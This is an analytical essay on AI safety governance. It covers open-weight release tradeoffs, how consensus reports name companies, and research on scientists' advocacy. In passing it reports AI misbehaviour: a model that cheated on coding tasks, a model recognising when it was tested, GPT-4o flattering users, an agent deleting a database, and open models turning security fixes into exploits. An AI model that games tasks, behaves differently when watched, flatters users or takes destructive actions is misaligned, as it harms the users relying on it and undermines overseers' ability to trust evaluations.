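Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier in hacking has probably shrunk since last year. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute warns that this leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that it is too late to keep powerful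 hacking abilities out of the wrong hands.

That conclusion is too strong if it means a few months are worthless. Six months is long enough to repair a lot of software, but far too short to develop and stockpile medicines against a new pathogen. So the same lag could justify keeping a model closed because of one risk but make little difference to another.

### What each side can claim

One argument for releasing weights is that few organizations can afford to train a leading model. Bengio and colleagues note in the International Report that training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so without published weights most of the world could only pay to use other companies' models. With the weights, a hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company, and researchers can adapt it to a language that no large developer serves. Many more people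 can also look for flaws. Safety research depends on access to weights, and O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could study them.

Releasing model weights also spreads power. If a few companies own all the capable models, they decide who may use them, at what price and for what purpose, and a failure at one company affects everyone who relies on it. This matters more as AI becomes more powerful. Anyone who fears that AI could help a small group seize control has a reason to want strong models to be widely available, and a lasting concentration of power might be as hard to undo as a release.

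The case against releasing model weights is that a mistaken release can't be undone. Websites that host models can take a dangerous one down, which stops casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can share it again. Nobody sees what people do with these copies. Malicious users may also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes had been published but had not yet reached users. Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws, and a browser maker can respond by delivering updates faster. But attackers can still target anyone among the browser's millions of users who hasn't installed the update.

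### People and bodies that have taken a position

Some of the scientists behind the International Report have taken sides elsewhere. Hinton, a senior adviser, has compared releasing the weights of big models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain. Elizabeth Seger, a member of the writing group, led *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which argued that for some models likely to appear soon, the risks of open release could outweigh the benefits. Two other members of the group, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, were lead authors of *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which Narayanan co-wrote. That paper argued that research had not yet shown how much risk open models add to what already exists.

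Bengio, a long-time supporter of open-source software, has become more cautious as models have improved. In a July 2024 essay he accepted that open release had done a lot of good, but argued that the dangers grow with capability and that company heads shouldn't decide alone whether to release a model.

Disagreement among these people is a plausible reason that their report gives no verdict. The 2026 Singapore contributors were similarly mixed. They included staff of Alibaba and Meta, which have published the weights of major models, and of Anthropic, which has not. But the Singapore text excluded policy, which may be enough to explain why it gives no verdict. Scope does not explain the omission from the *Science* paper, and nothing in the paper shows whether its authors disagreed or ran out of room.

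OpenAI and Meta have changed their positions in opposite directions. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model in February 2019 for fear of misuse, released it that November, and then published no new language model weights until August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in January 2025 that he thought the company was on the wrong side of history about releasing weights. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in July 2024 that open models would be safer than closed ones. A year later he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it released.

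Governments have taken positions too. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed. A year later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open models. The European Union's AI Act exempts free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes if their training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Companies can learn from the Act which rules apply to them, although *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) identifies significant gaps in how the Act and its code of practice handle hacking risks from open models.

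### When release can't be undone

Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights now or wait six months. Waiting would deprive society of 6 units of benefit. If the model is dangerous, publishing now would cause 1,000 units of harm. Assume for now that waiting would avert all of this harm, because the developer would discover the danger in time or defenders would be ready for it.

If the probability of harm is 1%, publishing now has an expected harm of 10 units, which is more than the 6 units lost by waiting, so the developer should wait. At 0.5%, the expected harm is 5 units, and the developer should publish. The threshold is 0.6%, and experts who disagree about the probability could easily end up on different sides of it.

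Now suppose the developer offers the same model only through its own servers and can withdraw it after a tenth of the harm has happened. Because the developer can withdraw the model, the expected harm of starting now is only 1 unit at the same 1% probability, and waiting no longer makes sense.

If the contributors take no position, the developer decides, and may publish if it gains from doing so. At 1%, the world is then 4 units worse off on average than if the contributors had advised waiting and the developer had listened. At 0.5%, it is 1 unit better off. A developer that waits on mistaken advice can still publish six months later, but no one can recall weights released while the contributors postponed the question to the next edition.

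The result depends heavily on the assumption that waiting averts the harm. Another developer may publish an equally dangerous model in three months, or nobody may use the extra time to prepare. The table shows the expected harm avoided if waiting removes all, half or a quarter of the danger. Waiting is worthwhile where the figure is above 6.

| Probability of harm | Waiting averts all of it | Half | A quarter |
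|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 5 |

If waiting averts only half of the harm, a 1% probability of harm no longer justifies waiting. This is the best reply to people who want developers to hold back individually, and it also supports a rule that binds several developers at once.

The example also understates the case for openness, because it fixes the loss from waiting at 6 units. The loss could be much larger if the delay helps one company entrench its power. If a developer renews the delay every six months, the loss recurs each time, and "wait until we are sure" can become a permanent ban that no one argued for.

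### A test before release

Scientists who can't agree on openness in general might still agree on a condition for releasing weights. For instance, they could say that a developer should publish weights only after independent testers have tried to retrain the model to do harm, on a stated budget, and found that its hacking and biology abilities stay below stated limits. Models that fail would stay on the developer's servers.

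Parts of this already exist. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI fine-tuned its 2025 open models for harm before release and found that they stayed below its high-capability thresholds. Casper and Mindermann list such testing as a research priority, but say that it is uncommon and that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. The testers would need a realistic attacker's budget and would have to let the model search for information, since a filtered model that fails a test without outside sources might pass when given the right document.

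Contributors would also have to choose a baseline. One option is "marginal risk", the amount that a release adds to the danger from existing models and other technologies. This avoids attributing to a new model what people could already do without it. But each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every release adds a 0.3% chance of catastrophe, four together add about 1.2%, even though none looks alarming on its own. Bengio and colleagues warn about this accumulation without choosing a baseline.

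The October 2026 release of Kimi K3.1 Pro by the Chinese company Moonshot shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse, which reduced its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot could fairly call the release a precaution because the model is less dangerous than the version it could have released, but a regulator could just as fairly call it a large increase in risk because the model scores nearly two and a half times as high as the one it replaced.

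The removal also may not last. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before training their models, but Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot built the new model on the same base as its predecessor and changed mainly the later training. The new model may therefore retain whatever the base had learned about hacking. Hacking also draws on general programming skill, which a company that sells a coding model has good reason to keep.

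Moonshot offered the model through its own apps first and promised to publish the weights by 4 November, less than two weeks after the announcement. Until then, Maier notes, nobody outside the company could check its figures. Testing a model before its weights are released would need an interval like this, but customers using an app can't find out what happens when someone retrains the model. Independent testers would need supervised access to the weights, and somebody would need the authority to stop the release if the testers found a problem.

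## Which companies are named, and for what

The consensus documents name companies, but they rarely include the information people need to make decisions about those companies. Anyone with the authority to stop a release has to use it against a particular company. An inspector deciding where to look first, or a health ministry choosing a supplier, also needs to know which developers are careful.

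### Counting the names

The counts below cover the *Science* paper and the 2026 Singapore text with its companion report on agents. They include AI developers and AI products, but exclude lists of contributors and references, independent testers, and firms in other industries, such as Boeing and Airbus. The main Singapore text is counted by sentence, so a sentence with two names counts once. Citations in brackets are counted separately because they give the source of evidence and are not assessments of the company.

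In their *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues name companies only in the acknowledgements, where authors declare their ties to them. The only product they name in the body is GPT-4, as an example of a model that people quickly adapted to browse the web and use other software.

In the main part of the 2026 Singapore text, Casper and Mindermann name an AI company or product in 18 sentences.

| What the sentence does | Count | Example |
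|---|---|---|
| Credits a company's research | 1 | Anthropic's work on AI and jobs |
| Gives a neutral example | 4 | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a capable but narrow system |
| Describes a dangerous ability or possible risk | 7 | The hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview |
| Describes misuse or a fault | 4 | GPT-4o's excessive flattery of its users |
| Presents a company's response as a good example | 2 | Anthropic's detection of automated cyberattacks |

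Eleven of the sentences are about Anthropic or its models, and two are about OpenAI or its products. The sentences name no other AI company. The remaining five are about AlphaFold, the open-source agent software OpenClaw, and two projects in which agents act online with little supervision.

Anthropic's share may simply reflect how much it publishes. The same pages contain 29 bracketed citations to documents by AI companies, 18 by Anthropic, seven by OpenAI, three by Google and one by Meta. Anthropic accounts for about 61% of the sentences and 62% of the citations.

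The companion report names far more companies: 17, counting subsidiaries with their parent companies. It sets out ten principles for managing agents, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs, and illustrates each with examples from industry. Google appears under eight of the principles, Anthropic and OpenAI under seven each, Microsoft under five, and Alibaba, IBM and Tencent under four each.

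Nearly all of these mentions are favourable. The contributors criticise OpenClaw, but they never name a company for failing to follow a principle. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own documentation, so a favourable mention often means only that a company has described a good practice. Meta and xAI don't appear, and a reader can't tell whether they lack these practices, haven't published them or weren't chosen as examples.

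The contributors have become more willing to name companies since 2025. In the 2025 chapters on assessing risk and building systems, Tegmark and colleagues mention AI developers only in citations. When they cite an Anthropic study of how people use AI, they credit it to "some researchers". The 2026 edition credits similar work to "researchers at Anthropic".

### Whether disclosure leads to naming

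The 2026 text seems to name companies mostly when they disclosed a problem themselves, and it attributes other failings to "some commercial providers" or "some AI companies". The table lists 11 problems in the main text that trace to particular companies or products, as a test of this impression.

| Problem | Named in the sentence? | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|
| Automated cyberattacks using Claude | Yes | Anthropic |
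| Flattery by GPT-4o | Yes | OpenAI |
| Claude 4.6 recognising that it was being tested | Yes | Anthropic, reporting an outside tester's finding |
| Security problems with OpenClaw | Yes | Outside researchers |
| A model that wrote "let's hack" and cheated on coding tasks | No | OpenAI |
| Models whose makers can't rule out a dangerous capability | No | Google, Anthropic and OpenAI |
| An agent that deleted a company's "codebase" | No | *Fortune* |
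| Agents that ignore websites' rules for automated visitors | No | Outside researchers |
| Over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI systems | No | Outside researchers |
| Chatbots involved in suicides | No | Outside researchers |
| Services without effective safeguards against "nudification" | No | None cited |

Three of the five problems that rest on a company's own account come with a name, compared with one of the other six. That fits the pattern, but the numbers are small. If someone assigned four names to these 11 problems at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The result also depends on how one classifies Claude 4.6, because the testing group Apollo Research noticed the behaviour and Anthropic published the finding. If that counts as an outside account, names appear in two of the four company accounts and two of the other seven.

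The "let's hack" case is the clearest counterexample. OpenAI researchers published it themselves, and Tegmark and colleagues cited OpenAI for it in 2025, but both editions attribute the behaviour to "an AI system". The text names OpenClaw even though outsiders found its problems, which makes it a counterexample in the other direction. However, OpenClaw is an open-source project without a large company's legal department behind it.

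Even the examples that fit do so imperfectly. Users complained publicly about GPT-4o's flattery before OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. The cyberattacks appear three times, once as misuse of Anthropic's model and twice as a good example of detection and response. One of the favourable passages mentions Anthropic "detecting and blocking an attempt". Anthropic's own account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), is less favourable to the company, reporting that the attackers tried about 30 targets and got into a small number of them.

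Some of the unnamed companies are easy to identify from the citations. For the deleted "codebase", the contributors cite Beatrice Nolan's July 2025 article in *Fortune*, which identifies the tool as Replit's coding agent. Her headline says that it wiped out a database, which is different from a codebase. For the agents that ignore websites' rules, they cite *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which documents individual agents by name. Casper is one of its authors, so he had helped publish names that the consensus text leaves out.

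The companies meant by "some commercial providers" are harder to identify. The phrase refers to services without effective safeguards against nudification, the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people. In January 2026 Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X after reports that people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to make such images. Grok fits the description, but the contributors cite no source at that point, and the plural suggests they had more than one provider in mind. The "AI companies" that revised their safety frameworks are even harder to identify, since the sentence about them gives no source, date or detail.

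### Demands on a whole class

In *Science*, Bengio and colleagues call on "major tech companies" to spend one-third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on "major AI companies" to make if-then commitments. But there is no list of these companies, so a firm can always say it isn't major.

Figures for the whole class also don't show which companies complied. Suppose five companies have equal research budgets, and two of them spend a third on safety while the other three spend 5%. The average is about 16%, the same as if all five spent 16% and none complied. A legislator who sees only the average can't tell whether any company already has a practice worth copying.

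Governments took a different approach at a summit in Seoul the day after the *Science* paper appeared. There, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments by name, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Anyone could then check the list against the published frameworks, and journalists and campaigners did. The International Report counts 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The count is a useful measure of the trend, but it doesn't identify the companies a regulator would need to contact.

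### Reasons to leave names out

None of the documents explains why it does or doesn't name companies. The Singapore contributors set out to rank research problems, which doesn't require a list of offenders.

One argument against naming companies is that facts about them go out of date quickly. A developer may fix a fault between the last draft and publication, and someone reading a year later may still blame the developer for it. This is a good argument against including ratings in an annual document, but a weaker one against describing past events, such as OpenAI's tests missing GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, because those descriptions stay true.

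Another possible explanation is defamation law. A Singaporean government agency organised the meeting and helped to write the text. In Singapore, as in England, someone sued for defamation generally has to prove that a damaging statement was true, and a case can be expensive even for the winner. But a company can hardly sue over its own admission, so legal caution would push authors towards the pattern that the 2026 text appears to show.

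The published names don't suggest that company staff kept their employers out of the text. People from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed in 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI are the two developers whose problems are described by name. xAI had no staff on the list and was not named. Staff may have softened particular sentences, but only the drafts would show that.

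The best reason not to name companies is fairness to those that disclose their problems. Suppose two developers each have ten serious incidents in a year, and the first reports eight while the second reports one. A text that names companies only from their own reports will make the first look eight times as dangerous. Other developers may then report less, and everyone will know less about the risks.

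Leaving out all the names would remove this penalty, but also any credit for candour. It would be better to name the companies that publish nothing as well, so that silence also counts against a company. A legal duty to report incidents would help even more, because every developer would have to disclose them. The 2026 contributors ask policymakers for something close to this when they call for better reporting from frontier developers.

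### Organisations that grade companies

Several of the scientists have graded companies by name elsewhere. Bengio, Russell and Maharaj were on the seven-member review panel for the Future of Life Institute's first *AI Safety Index*, published in December 2024. The panel gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C, and Meta the worst, an F. Four months later all three were on the planning committee for the first Singapore text, which contains no such judgements. They had already put their names to judgements of individual companies, so a lack of opinion can't explain their absence from the text.

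For the December 2025 edition, eight reviewers, again including Russell and Maharaj, graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. They used public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The index depends heavily on what companies choose to publish, so it partly measures openness. Its publisher campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so a company with a poor grade can question its neutrality.

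SaferAI grades companies' written safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company could score well and then ignore its own framework. Murray was also a chapter lead of the International Report, which does not score companies.

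Gray Swan, a security company that helped run the competition with 60,000 successful attacks, tests how models behave. Two models from the same company can behave quite differently. A single grade for the company would hide the difference, so a buyer choosing a model needs to know the model's name more than its maker's.

METR examines companies' arguments instead of giving letter grades, so it can identify the weak step in an argument. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but disputed parts of the reasoning. For such reviews, METR depends on the company to share its evidence.

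### Whether grading changes conduct

The evidence from AI is limited. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers invited companies to submit information and some disclosed details they had never published. By December 2025 the average had fallen to about 41. Neither the rise nor the fall cleanly measures the index's effect, because the researchers had changed both the indicators and the set of companies and had no comparison group of ungraded companies.

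Other industries provide better evidence because researchers have found or created comparison groups. In *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (2003), Judith Hibbard, Jean Stockard and Martin Tusler studied hospitals in Wisconsin, where an employers' group had published safety and quality ratings for 24 hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned the state's other hospitals to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report. Hospitals with public ratings made the most effort to improve, particularly where they had scored badly. Those 24 hospitals were not chosen at random, so they may have differed in other ways, but the comparison with private reports suggests that publicity prompts more effort than information alone.

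In *Regulation by Shaming*, Matthew Johnson (2020) found that publicizing one employer's fine had a large effect on other workplaces nearby. The American workplace safety regulator issued press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff, so Johnson could compare the areas around workplaces just above and just below it. After a press release, nearby workplaces broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries. He calculated that the regulator would have needed 210 inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. Employers who read about a neighbour's fine knew that the same regulator could fine them, whereas a nonprofit that gives an AI company a D has no power to fine other companies.

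One of the most famous successes of public disclosure has not held up. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades, and Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) estimated in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that this reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) reexamined the result with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, and found the same apparent improvement in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades were introduced, and its end had been mistaken for an effect of the policy. AI transparency scores have no comparison group, so their rise and fall could be misinterpreted in the same way.

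Grades can also do harm. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite, 2003) found that doctors and hospitals responded partly by avoiding sicker patients, whose health then got worse. The published rates adjusted for how ill patients were, but doctors could see risks that the adjustment missed.

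AI developers have similar opportunities. They can train a model on scenarios like those in a public test, or work on a framework's wording instead of on safeguards. Models can now often recognise a test, as Apollo found with Claude 4.6, and may behave better during it than they do with customers. Graders can make this harder by keeping some scenarios secret, changing them often and checking the results against incidents in actual use. To check against incidents, they would need reports from every developer they grade.

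## Whether holding back protects trust and agreement

A scope clause or a fear of being sued can explain a particular gap in a consensus document. Defenders of cautious joint texts also make three broader arguments, which would explain nearly all the gaps. They argue that caution keeps rival states and companies in the same discussions, leaves choices about values to elected governments, and protects the credibility that makes people read the documents.

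Casper and Mindermann argue that companies and nations often compete on AI, but that agreeing on research priorities and sharing many of the results "serves every party at little to no competitive cost". In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority describe the 2025 text as "a common language for international collaboration". Bengio and colleagues say that the International Report doesn't endorse "any particular policy or regulatory approach", which leaves the choice to governments.

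Climate scientists have been more explicit about credibility. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 of them, describes a fear that scientists who advocate will lose the public's trust, and a separate fear that colleagues will doubt their objectivity. In the Eos article *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*, John Kotcher, a communication researcher who spent four years at the US National Academy of Sciences, spoke of "a lot of normative pressure against anything that could be construed as advocacy".

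### Keeping rivals at one table

Attendance in Singapore fits the argument about rivals. In 2026, American and Chinese developers sent staff, as did government bodies from China, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea. But holding back doesn't guarantee that every country will take part. The International Report recommends no policies, yet its list of countries that nominated members to its advisory panel includes China but not the United States. The list gives no reason, and many researchers at American universities still took part.

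Holding back isn't always necessary for agreement. Chinese and Western scientists signed both the halt clause in *Science* and the Beijing red lines. Even the mixed group in Singapore accepted the statement that better methods are "not enough without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". This is close to a call for regulation, though it doesn't specify the mechanisms or who should impose them.

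Larger groups have a harder time agreeing. Suppose each contributor independently has a 1% chance of refusing to sign a particular clause. A group of 25 then has a 78% chance of accepting it unanimously, while a group of 100 has a 37% chance. If each contributor's chance of refusing is 5%, the chances of unanimity fall to 28% and 0.6%. Real contributors bargain and influence one another, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly a veto becomes likely as a group grows.

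The voting rule matters even more than the size of the group. If 90% support were enough, a clause that each member had a 5% chance of refusing would pass in the group of 100 about 99% of the time. Under the Singapore organisers' looser standard of broad consensus, a few objectors would not necessarily have kept a clause out. But organisers might reasonably drop a popular clause to keep a small minority that included everyone from one country or one leading company.

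### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that people can often agree on what to do without agreeing on why, which suits a divided committee. They may all want to protect an endangered species, for instance, although one believes in duties to nature, another worries about ecological stability and another hopes for new medicines. Judges can likewise agree on who should win a case while holding different theories of justice.

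In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy, where researchers worried about near-term harms often seemed at odds with those worried about long-term ones. They proposed that the two groups work together on selected policy projects without having to resolve their differences. Stix later joined the writing group of the 2026 International Report, and Maas was one of its informal reviewers.

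The call in *Science* to spend a third of research budgets on "safety and ethical use" fits Sunstein's description well, because someone who fears extinction and someone who mainly fears unreliable or unfair systems can both sign it. The Singapore research agenda fits too. Casper and Mindermann point out that uncertainty about safety is holding back adoption, so a company that wants to sell more agents can support better tests. A campaigner who wants to stop development can support the same tests because they may show when to stop.

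Much of the International Report describes shared concerns and leaves the measures open. Sunstein called agreements of this kind "incompletely specified", meaning that people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires in a particular case. Constitutions are full of them. A country can guarantee free speech while its citizens argue about libel, because courts will work out the details later. Legislators have to work out the details of a scientific report themselves, because no court will do it for them.

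Sunstein's idea is therefore a better defence of the *Science* paper than of the texts that commit to less. It suggests that a divided group should look for measures first and worry less about agreeing on how to describe the danger.

A pause is harder to agree on because it is so burdensome that people who disagree about the size of the risk will soon disagree about whether to pause. Leaving the size of the risk unsettled can help a committee agree on measures that impose little burden or serve many purposes, such as incident reporting, but it probably can't produce a joint call for a pause.

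### How much evidence is enough

The argument about elected governments assumes that scientists can report the facts and let ministers supply the values. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't fully separate the two. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison should require stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

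Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from the evidence. Heather Douglas extended it to earlier stages of research in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). In one of her examples, pathologists studying the toxic chemical dioxin disagreed about which slides of rat liver showed cancer. Counting borderline slides as cancerous could overstate dioxin's danger, and counting them as non-cancerous could understate it, so the pathologists had to choose which error to risk before there was any result to report.

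A sentence in the 2026 Singapore text shows how this applies to AI: "'High' levels of biological weapon misuse risks are no longer ruled out." Before a developer can rule out a danger, it has to decide how small the remaining chance must be. Suppose wrongly ruling out the danger is *K* times as bad as wrongly failing to rule it out. The developer then minimizes the expected harm from error by ruling out the danger only if its probability is below 1/(1 + *K*).

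That threshold is 10% when *K* is 9 and 1% when *K* is 99. If the tests leave a 5% chance of danger, a company with a *K* of 9 will rule out danger and a company with a *K* of 99 will not, even though they agree on every fact.

Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) defends the separation of facts and values by arguing that scientists don't have to accept or reject the risky hypothesis. They can report a more cautious finding that is beyond reasonable doubt, and let others decide what to do. In this example, they might report that the evidence puts the probability of danger between 2% and 10%. A minister whose *K* is 99 would know to act, because the whole range is above her threshold of 1%. A minister whose *K* is 24 would know that she needs better evidence, because her threshold of 4% falls inside the range.

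Casper and Mindermann hedge in the next sentence by attributing the finding to "multiple model developers". A claim about what companies have reported is easy to check and leaves Rudner little to object to. But it still rests on a value judgement, because the companies chose how much evidence was enough. A minister who relies on the sentence adopts their choice without learning what it was, which is odd when the policy is to leave values to elected governments.

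Betz's solution also has a limit, because a finding can be too cautious to be useful. For example, nobody could doubt that the probability lies between 0% and 100%. Anyone who chooses a narrower range must weigh the risk of being wrong against the harm of telling the minister nothing, so a milder version of Rudner's problem returns. Betz could fairly reply that scientists treat many things as settled without weighing the consequences of error each time, and that a sensible range can be one of them.

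Even if Betz is right, his argument justifies scientists' silence only about how much risk is acceptable, not about their estimates of the risk itself. Bengio and colleagues write that a clear understanding of the risks will let institutions act in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of those risks, yet they give no figure for the likelihood of loss of control.

Values also affect which risks a document covers. After consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to emerging risks and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the first edition had covered. They wanted to avoid duplicating other work, including a United Nations panel's. That is a sensible reason, but a government that cared most about privacy might have chosen differently.

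### What advocacy costs a scientist

Researchers have tested the credibility argument directly. In the summer of 2014, Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the experiment that they published as *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They showed 1,235 American adults a biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson, described either as a climate scientist or as a television station's chief meteorologist. Each participant then read one of six Facebook posts by him. Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, describes the posts:

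- a new finding about carbon dioxide
- the finding with information about the risks of climate change
- the pros and cons of two policies
- a call for action that didn't say what to do
- a call to limit emissions from power plants
- a call to build more nuclear power plants

Only the call for nuclear power damaged Wilson's credibility, and according to Eos the damage was slight. Jacobs notes that just over half of Americans opposed building nuclear plants at the time. The researchers concluded that people may object to a scientist's position even if they don't object to advocacy itself.

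The other results don't prove that advocacy is harmless. With about 206 people reading each post, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two posts of about 0.28 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. It could easily have missed a smaller difference. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, by one of Kotcher's co-authors, adds that participants found all six posts more scientific than political, so the experiment didn't test openly partisan statements.

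In *Controversy matters*, the same group (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) varied the subject, asking 2,453 Americans about scientists who discussed flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some scientists only gave information, while others recommended a controversial or uncontroversial solution. The results below come from a *Correction* that the group issued in 2019 after finding errors in its data. Compared with giving information only, recommending a controversial solution reduced credibility for flu (a coefficient of −0.38), raised it for severe weather (+0.26) and made almost no difference for climate change (−0.01). Recommending an uncontroversial solution for flu raised credibility (+0.22). Credibility depended partly on whether people thought the scientist wanted to serve the public.

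Activism seems to hurt a scientist's credibility slightly more than advocacy does. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, showed 491 Americans profiles of two environmental scientists, one who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and another who gave public lectures and spoke to the media. Participants thought the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. The effect was about 0.15 standard deviations, small enough that Kotcher's study could have missed it. In a second experiment with 636 people, a scientist's civil disobedience also lowered trust in the scientist's field.

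Besides campaigning, however, the activists in the first experiment told participants that their research was closely aligned with their politics, which few signatories of a consensus document would say. Thürmer and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which climate scientists gained credibility by writing opinion pieces that gave information and suggested education campaigns. The gain disappeared when they recommended regulation and mandates. This is a reason for caution when drafting a licensing clause, but it doesn't show that scientists who recommend regulation end up less credible than those who only give information.

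### When a journal backs a candidate

The largest loss of trust came from an openly partisan act, the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in October 2020. The following summer, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. Half read about the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

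| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) |

The figures are in standard deviations. If answers followed a bell curve, a drop of 0.85 would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 20th percentile, and a drop of 0.13 only to about the 45th. The effect also extended to behavior. When Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants, the share of Trump supporters who asked for one from *Nature* fell from 37% to 23%.

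Zhang found little evidence that *Nature*'s endorsement changed anyone's view of either candidate. It also didn't significantly change participants' belief in human-caused climate change or in scientists' agreement about it. Trump supporters who had expected *Nature* to endorse someone lost less trust than those who hadn't. Zhang measured the effects only once, so they may have faded.

None of the AI documents endorses a party or candidate, so this result is a poor argument against calling for a pause or rules on open weights. It would be more relevant if one party made opposition to AI regulation part of its identity, because readers might then see technical recommendations as partisan.

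Most people do not object in general to scientists taking part in policy. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, and 21% disagreed that they should be more involved in policymaking.

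This survey can't show what happens to trust when scientists take a position. People who like the idea of advocacy may still dislike a particular demand, as Wilson found with nuclear power. Right-leaning and conservative respondents were also less supportive of scientists' involvement. Cologna and colleagues found that people rated scientists lower on openness to others' views than on competence, honesty or goodwill. A consensus document might therefore gain more trust by reporting where its contributors disagree than by avoiding those subjects.

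### What an uncertain number costs

Giving a probability or a range of dates is a different kind of commitment from recommending a policy and has different risks. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read short texts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Some saw a single figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

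Across the four experiments, the numerical range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.03, which was indistinguishable from zero. The verbal warning lowered trust more, by 0.55 for the figure and 0.21 for the source. The researchers then showed readers different versions of a live BBC News article about unemployment and questioned 1,531 of them. A range around the figure made it seem more uncertain but didn't significantly reduce trust in it or in the statisticians.

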